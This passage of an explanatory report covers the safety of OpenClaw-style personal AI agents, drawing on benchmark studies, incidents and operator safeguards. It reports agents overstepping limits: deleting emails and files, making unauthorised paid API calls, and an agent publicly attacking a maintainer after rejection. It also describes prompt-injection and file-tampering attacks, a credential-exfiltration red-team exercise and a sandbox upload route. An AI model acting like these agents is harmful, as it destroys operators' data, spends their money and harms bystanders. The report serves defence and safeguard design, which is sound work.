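| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 88 per model, five runs each | Harmful actions rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% after tampering |

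The audit by Hu and colleagues is the closest to ordinary use, because many of its cases involve no attacker. The agent did well when instructions were clear but failed every case in which they were ambiguous. When told to "Protect the environment", it deleted some files in its workspace. The researchers think it may have taken "environment" to mean the folder it was working in.

The 34 cases cover six categories, so each category has only about six cases. If an agent fails all six cases in a category, its true rate of safe behaviour could still be as high as 39%. The overall figure also combines very different failures, such as writing a discriminatory law for a fictional game and deleting the wrong files. Hu and colleagues point out that even a small failure rate adds up for a single operator, who at 5% per task would have a 92% chance of at least one unsafe result in 50 tasks.

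Wei and colleagues built realistic workplaces in five professions, with conversations of up to 64 turns. The attacks succeeded most often through skills (69%), then email (61%) and web pages (38%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model and never forwarded login details or carried out a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did each in about 60% of the relevant cases.

They also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other frameworks, NemoClaw and Nanobot. The overall attack success rate was 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, compared with 40.0% in OpenClaw. With at most 120 cases per framework, gaps this small could be due to chance. The pattern of attacks also changed, with email more dangerous than skills in Nanobot. Results from one framework therefore may not hold in another, even with the same model.

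Wang, Tu and colleagues used the most realistic setup of the three, an OpenClaw agent on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They confirmed each harmful action with outside evidence, such as a delivered email or a refund recorded by Stripe. If the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, they counted the attack as failed.

The results without tampering may be the most useful for an operator whom nobody is attacking. The agents still carried out the harmful action without asking in about a quarter of those runs, ranging from 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tampering raised the average to 64.3% through the persona and instruction files, 68.3% through skills and 74.4% through memory. Opus 4.6 remained the most resistant model, but its rate at least tripled with each kind of tampering.

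### What the tests still leave out

Attacks are much more common in these tests than in the reported incidents. In the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 62 of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test involved no attacker. ClawSafety and *Your Agent, Their Asset* are mainly about attacks, as is a newer benchmark, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), which contains 406 adversarial tasks. Attacks are easier to turn into a test because the researcher decides in advance what the agent must not do. To test for mistakes, the researcher has to find an ordinary task in which the agent goes wrong without being attacked.

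The tested models are also getting old. The newest is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran in the researchers' own loop rather than in OpenClaw. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how a new OpenClaw agent behaves today.

Other conditions from the incidents are missing or appear only separately:

- Time is short. The rebuilt incidents allow at most 26 turns and ClawSafety 64, whereas MJ Rathbun's agent worked for 59 hours in one stretch.
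- The compaction studies don't test whether the operator can still stop the agent. The stop studies use short tasks that never fill the context window.
- None of the three OpenClaw studies measures runaway bills, such as the one from the DN42 scan.
- None of them switches models partway through a job, as happened to Sebastien Guillemot.
- Harm to strangers appears mostly as leaked data or unwanted payments, not as a public attack on someone's reputation.

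A good next test would be to compare MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md with and without the line "Don't stand down". A researcher could build an imitation of GitHub, have a simulated maintainer reject the agent's code so that no real maintainer would have to read the agent's posts, and use a program to save every post that named the maintainer. People could then judge which posts were attacks without knowing which version had produced them. With a few hundred runs of each version, the line's effect would be clear unless it was quite small.

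## How to run an agent so that a mistake stays small

An agent with a 1% failure rate can pass three hundred test runs in a row, so an operator also has to limit how much a single failure can destroy. Most safeguards for this come from ordinary computer security.

### A rule in the prompt and a permission the agent lacks

Summer Yue told her agent in the chat not to act until she approved. She could also have connected it to Gmail with read-only permission. Google's servers would then have refused every request to move an email to the Trash, whether or not compaction had removed her instruction.

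Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also distinguishes what an agent tends to do from what it can do. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step told Claude to read the employee's AWS login details from a file and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. Blocking access to the file would have prevented the theft in every attempt.

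A written rule also has to anticipate what the agent might do. The Codex user dev112 prohibited the agent from using the ChatGPT website but not the paid API, an omission that would have been harmless if the agent hadn't been able to read the API keys. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 says they have since added a rule against paid calls to every task. Such rules are worth adding, and for some behaviour, such as what an agent writes about other people, a rule may be the only control available.

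### Separate accounts and limited access

An operator can first give the agent its own email address, chat account and API keys. If an echo loop caused Chris Boyd's flood of iMessages, a separate account would probably have prevented it. Separate keys also let the operator see which charges came from the agent. This safeguard fails if the agent uses a browser that is still logged in to the operator's own accounts.

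The next step is to give those accounts only the access the task needs. A restricted AWS key would have prevented most of the DN42 bill. Operators can also limit access to files. Anthropic says Claude Cowork lets users make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Blocking deletions would probably have saved Nick Davidov's family photos, which Cowork deleted, though an agent might still overwrite files.

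Access tends to grow over time, as it did when Yue moved from a test inbox to her real one. Forgotten keys are also a risk, because an agent can read any password or key stored as plain text in a file it can open. OpenClaw can store a reference in place of the key, but this only helps once the operator has done it for every key. After the unexpected bill, dev112 disabled the keys in the project folder, searched for other copies and replaced the keys with new ones.

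### A sandbox

A sandbox that exposed only the project folder would have protected the home folders of Matt Shumer and Sebastien Guillemot, but not Yue's emails, which were on Google's servers.

OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a container, a type of sandbox with its own file system. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the default container has no network connection and can't change its own system files. But the Gateway runs outside the container, so the agent can still send chat messages through it.

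Sandboxes can fail in several ways:

- The sandbox may not cover the session in use. OpenClaw has a setting called "non-main" that leaves the operator's main chat outside the sandbox, and an "elevated" mode that lets commands run outside it.
- It may cover only some tools. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to Claude's own file tools or to connected servers.
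- A link inside an allowed folder may lead out of it, as in Craig's project. The software has to find out where a link leads before it decides whether to allow access. OpenClaw checks the path both before and after following links.
- An allowed website may offer more than the operator expected. Cowork's sandbox let Claude contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to do to work at all. A researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents there, into an attacker's account. Anthropic has since blocked this route.

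OpenClaw seems about right when it says in its June 2026 documentation that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but helps "when the model does something dumb".

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the agent from reaching its operator's personal files but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent published the attack through the GitHub account and blog it had been given for its work. Cutting off its network access would have prevented the post, but it would also have kept the agent from contributing to any software project. To protect third parties, the operator would have had to review posts before they went out.

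### Backups the agent cannot reach

With a current backup, Craig could have restored the 48,218 project files he lost. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, such as a disk that is normally unplugged or an online account whose password the agent doesn't have. A second folder on the same computer isn't enough. A service that copies every deletion to the backup works only if it also keeps old versions, as Dropbox did for William Baude.

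The more often an operator makes backups, the less they can lose. Guillemot lost about a week's work, and a nightly backup would have limited the loss to a day. But backups cannot undo a sent message, so they would not have helped Boyd's contacts or Rob Pike.

The agent's own records also need a backup. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises making one before upgrading, because the new version moves stored conversations into a database. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists "full backups" among the changes in the October release. Operators should check whether these backups include their own documents, and store the backups on another machine.

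### A spending limit that stops the run

dev112's July bill passed $800 despite a $600 account limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic top-ups. dev112 now recommends treating such limits as warnings and not relying on them to stop spending.

A small prepaid balance with automatic top-ups turned off is a better limit on spending, because the provider refuses further calls when the money runs out. It would also have limited the cost of AutoGPT's loops. For an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, like Lobstar Wilde, the equivalent is to keep only a small amount in the wallet.

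Rented servers are harder to limit, because AWS's billing alerts can come too late. It is safer to restrict which types of server the agent's key can rent, and how many.

### An approval gate and the people who click through it

An approval gate enforced by software would have let Yue refuse the first deletion. It would probably also have saved the PocketOS database, if the user had read the request.

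People often don't read an agent's approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything without looking makes the right choice 999 times and saves a few seconds each time. Careful reading almost never changes the decision, so people gradually stop doing it.

The best recent evidence on how well users screen permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of them. Those approved requests may all have been safe, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

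The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode, in which another model checks each action. But even if people working on their own files caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

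Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and would have allowed the other 116. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

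Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably rejected some plans over taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read a request when it is rare and describes something they care about. A single request such as "Move 412 emails to the Trash?" is better than 412 separate requests, or one that shows only a line of code.

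A sandbox also makes most permission requests unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%. This is a good reason to set up the sandbox before the gate.

Many users weaken the approval step themselves. About 43% of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that allows any command starting with, for example, `python`. Since a Python program can delete files or send data, such a rule allows almost anything. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a list of allowed programs with a similar weakness. If the operator allows a mail program so that the agent can read email, the agent can also use it to delete email, unless the rule restricts the rest of the command. An optional setting, off by default, catches code typed directly into a command.

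Even an attentive operator can approve a harmful script. Craig would have seen a request to run a cleanup script, with nothing to suggest that the script would follow links into the live project.

An approval gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. OpenClaw blocks the command by default in that case, so a job that needs approval at three in the morning fails instead of running without it.

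### A stop control outside the chat

Yue's agent stopped when she ended its processes at the computer. If she could have done that from her phone at 6:01, she would have lost fewer emails. An operator can stop an agent on a rented server through the hosting company's website. To stop one on a home computer while away, the operator needs a way to log in remotely.

Stopping the agent doesn't stop everything it has started. The DN42 agent's five servers would have kept running and costing money without it, and a scheduled job can start an agent again the next morning. After stopping the process, the operator should revoke the agent's keys, turn off its scheduled jobs and shut down anything it rented. An agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, too quickly for any stop control to have saved it.

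### A log

A log can prevent a second incident by showing what caused the first, though it doesn't prevent the first. A log might also have settled who chose to attack Shambaugh. The log should be on another machine or with another company, where the agent can't change it.

The agent's own log may also be incomplete, as Codex's was in dev112's case. OpenAI could have recorded the paid calls on its side, but dev112 had not turned on request logging, which doesn't cover past calls. When OpenAI's support team asked for example request numbers, dev112 had none.

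A sandbox can make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to watch their computers. Cowork can now export its event logs, but administrators see them only after the events have happened.

### Checking the safeguards

These checks need dummy files and test accounts. Guillemot lost his home folder because an agent tested a safeguard on the real one.

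| Safeguard | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Open the agent's browser and see which services it can use without a password |
| Limited access | Tell the agent to delete a dummy email; run `openclaw secrets audit --check` to find keys in plain text |
| Sandbox | Run `openclaw sandbox explain`, then tell the agent to read a dummy file outside its folder |
| Backups | Restore one file, then try to delete a dummy backup using the agent's login |
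| Spending limit | Set a limit of one dollar on a test account and let a program exceed it |
| Approval gate | Run `openclaw exec-policy show`, then refuse a harmless command and see whether it runs anyway |
| Stop control | Start a job that writes the time to a file every second, stop it from a phone and see whether the file keeps growing |
| Log | Have the agent write a program that calls a model, and look for that call in the log |

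The access and sandbox tests pass only if the software itself blocks the action. If the model declines to delete the dummy email, the operator still does not know whether the permission settings would have prevented the deletion, and should run the command directly instead.

### OpenClaw's defaults and NanoClaw

An operator who installs OpenClaw and changes nothing gets few of these safeguards. OpenClaw's documentation confirms both of The Register's complaints about version 2.0, that the sandbox is inactive and that secrets are unencrypted. According to the documentation, the software is by default "a personal assistant for one trusted operator" and runs commands on the operator's computer without asking for approval. The documentation also states that the software stores secrets in an ordinary database file that only the operator's user account can open, and it recommends an outside password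 manager such as 1Password to anyone who needs more protection.

The sandbox is more important than encrypting the stored secrets. Encryption would protect a copied database from a thief who didn't also get the key. But the Gateway has to decrypt the secrets to use them, so an agent with full access to the same computer might be able to decrypt them too. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk to protect the data if a laptop is stolen.

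The main defaults don't seem to have changed since. In May, the documentation called running without approvals "YOLO mode" and listed it as the default. In late November, OpenClaw still listed full access with no approval requests as the default. A stricter preset, "cautious", asks about any command that isn't on the allowed list. An operator can apply it by stopping the Gateway and running `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`.

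Commercial coding agents now have safer defaults. Codex starts in a sandbox, and Claude Code has used auto mode by default on most individual plans since August. OpenClaw could also turn its sandbox on by default and let people who need full access turn it off. Some would do so immediately, but beginners would give the agent full access only if they chose to.

NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, is designed to run its agents in containers. VentureBeat wrote that this gives attackers fewer targets and may suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary. NanoClaw is a better starting point than OpenClaw for someone worried about their files, but a container doesn't limit what an agent can do with a mailbox. A NanoClaw agent with full access to Gmail could empty an inbox just as Yue's agent did.

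### Whether an agent is useful only when it is dangerous

Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, thinks trying to make OpenClaw safe is a lost cause. In a passage that The Shamblog quotes, she writes that it is "only useful when it's dangerous" and that removing its dangerous abilities just rebuilds ChatGPT "with extra steps".

Nick LeCompte, a reader of the blog, replied that programmers used to make the same excuse for unsafe tricks in C. He thinks someone who can't handle the dangerous version should accept a slower, safer one. He added that the people who sneer at ChatGPT for being restricted have no idea how to fix their own agent after it has hurt a bystander.

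Durnas is right about some tasks, such as answering invitations, which require the same combination of abilities that attackers exploit. Narrow access also takes work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new ability.

But many useful tasks need much less access. With read-only access, an agent can find the date of the school play, prepare a morning briefing or list the emails worth deleting. It can also draft replies for the operator to send. Such an agent still offers more than a chatbot, because it works from the operator's own mail and calendar and can run on a schedule. Narrow access can even let an agent work with less supervision, since an operator can leave it running overnight if the worst it can do is ruin a copy of one folder.

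I think Durnas's argument is strongest against giving an agent every permission at once. An operator can start with read-only access and add one permission at a time, when a task needs it and the possible loss is acceptable.

### Official restrictions and standards

In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, including on office computers, because they were worried about unauthorised deletions, data leaks and energy use. The restrictions were not aimed at people using OpenClaw at home, and several local governments were offering support to businesses built around it.

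The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agents' identity, authorisation and security. Identity standards would help people like Shambaugh find out who is behind an agent. Authorisation standards could help operators more directly, because an operator can only grant the permissions that a service offers. Gmail, for example, has no permission that lets a program archive emails without also letting it move them to the Trash. For now, anyone who wants an agent to tidy their inbox has to either trust it with deletion as well or require it to get approval first.
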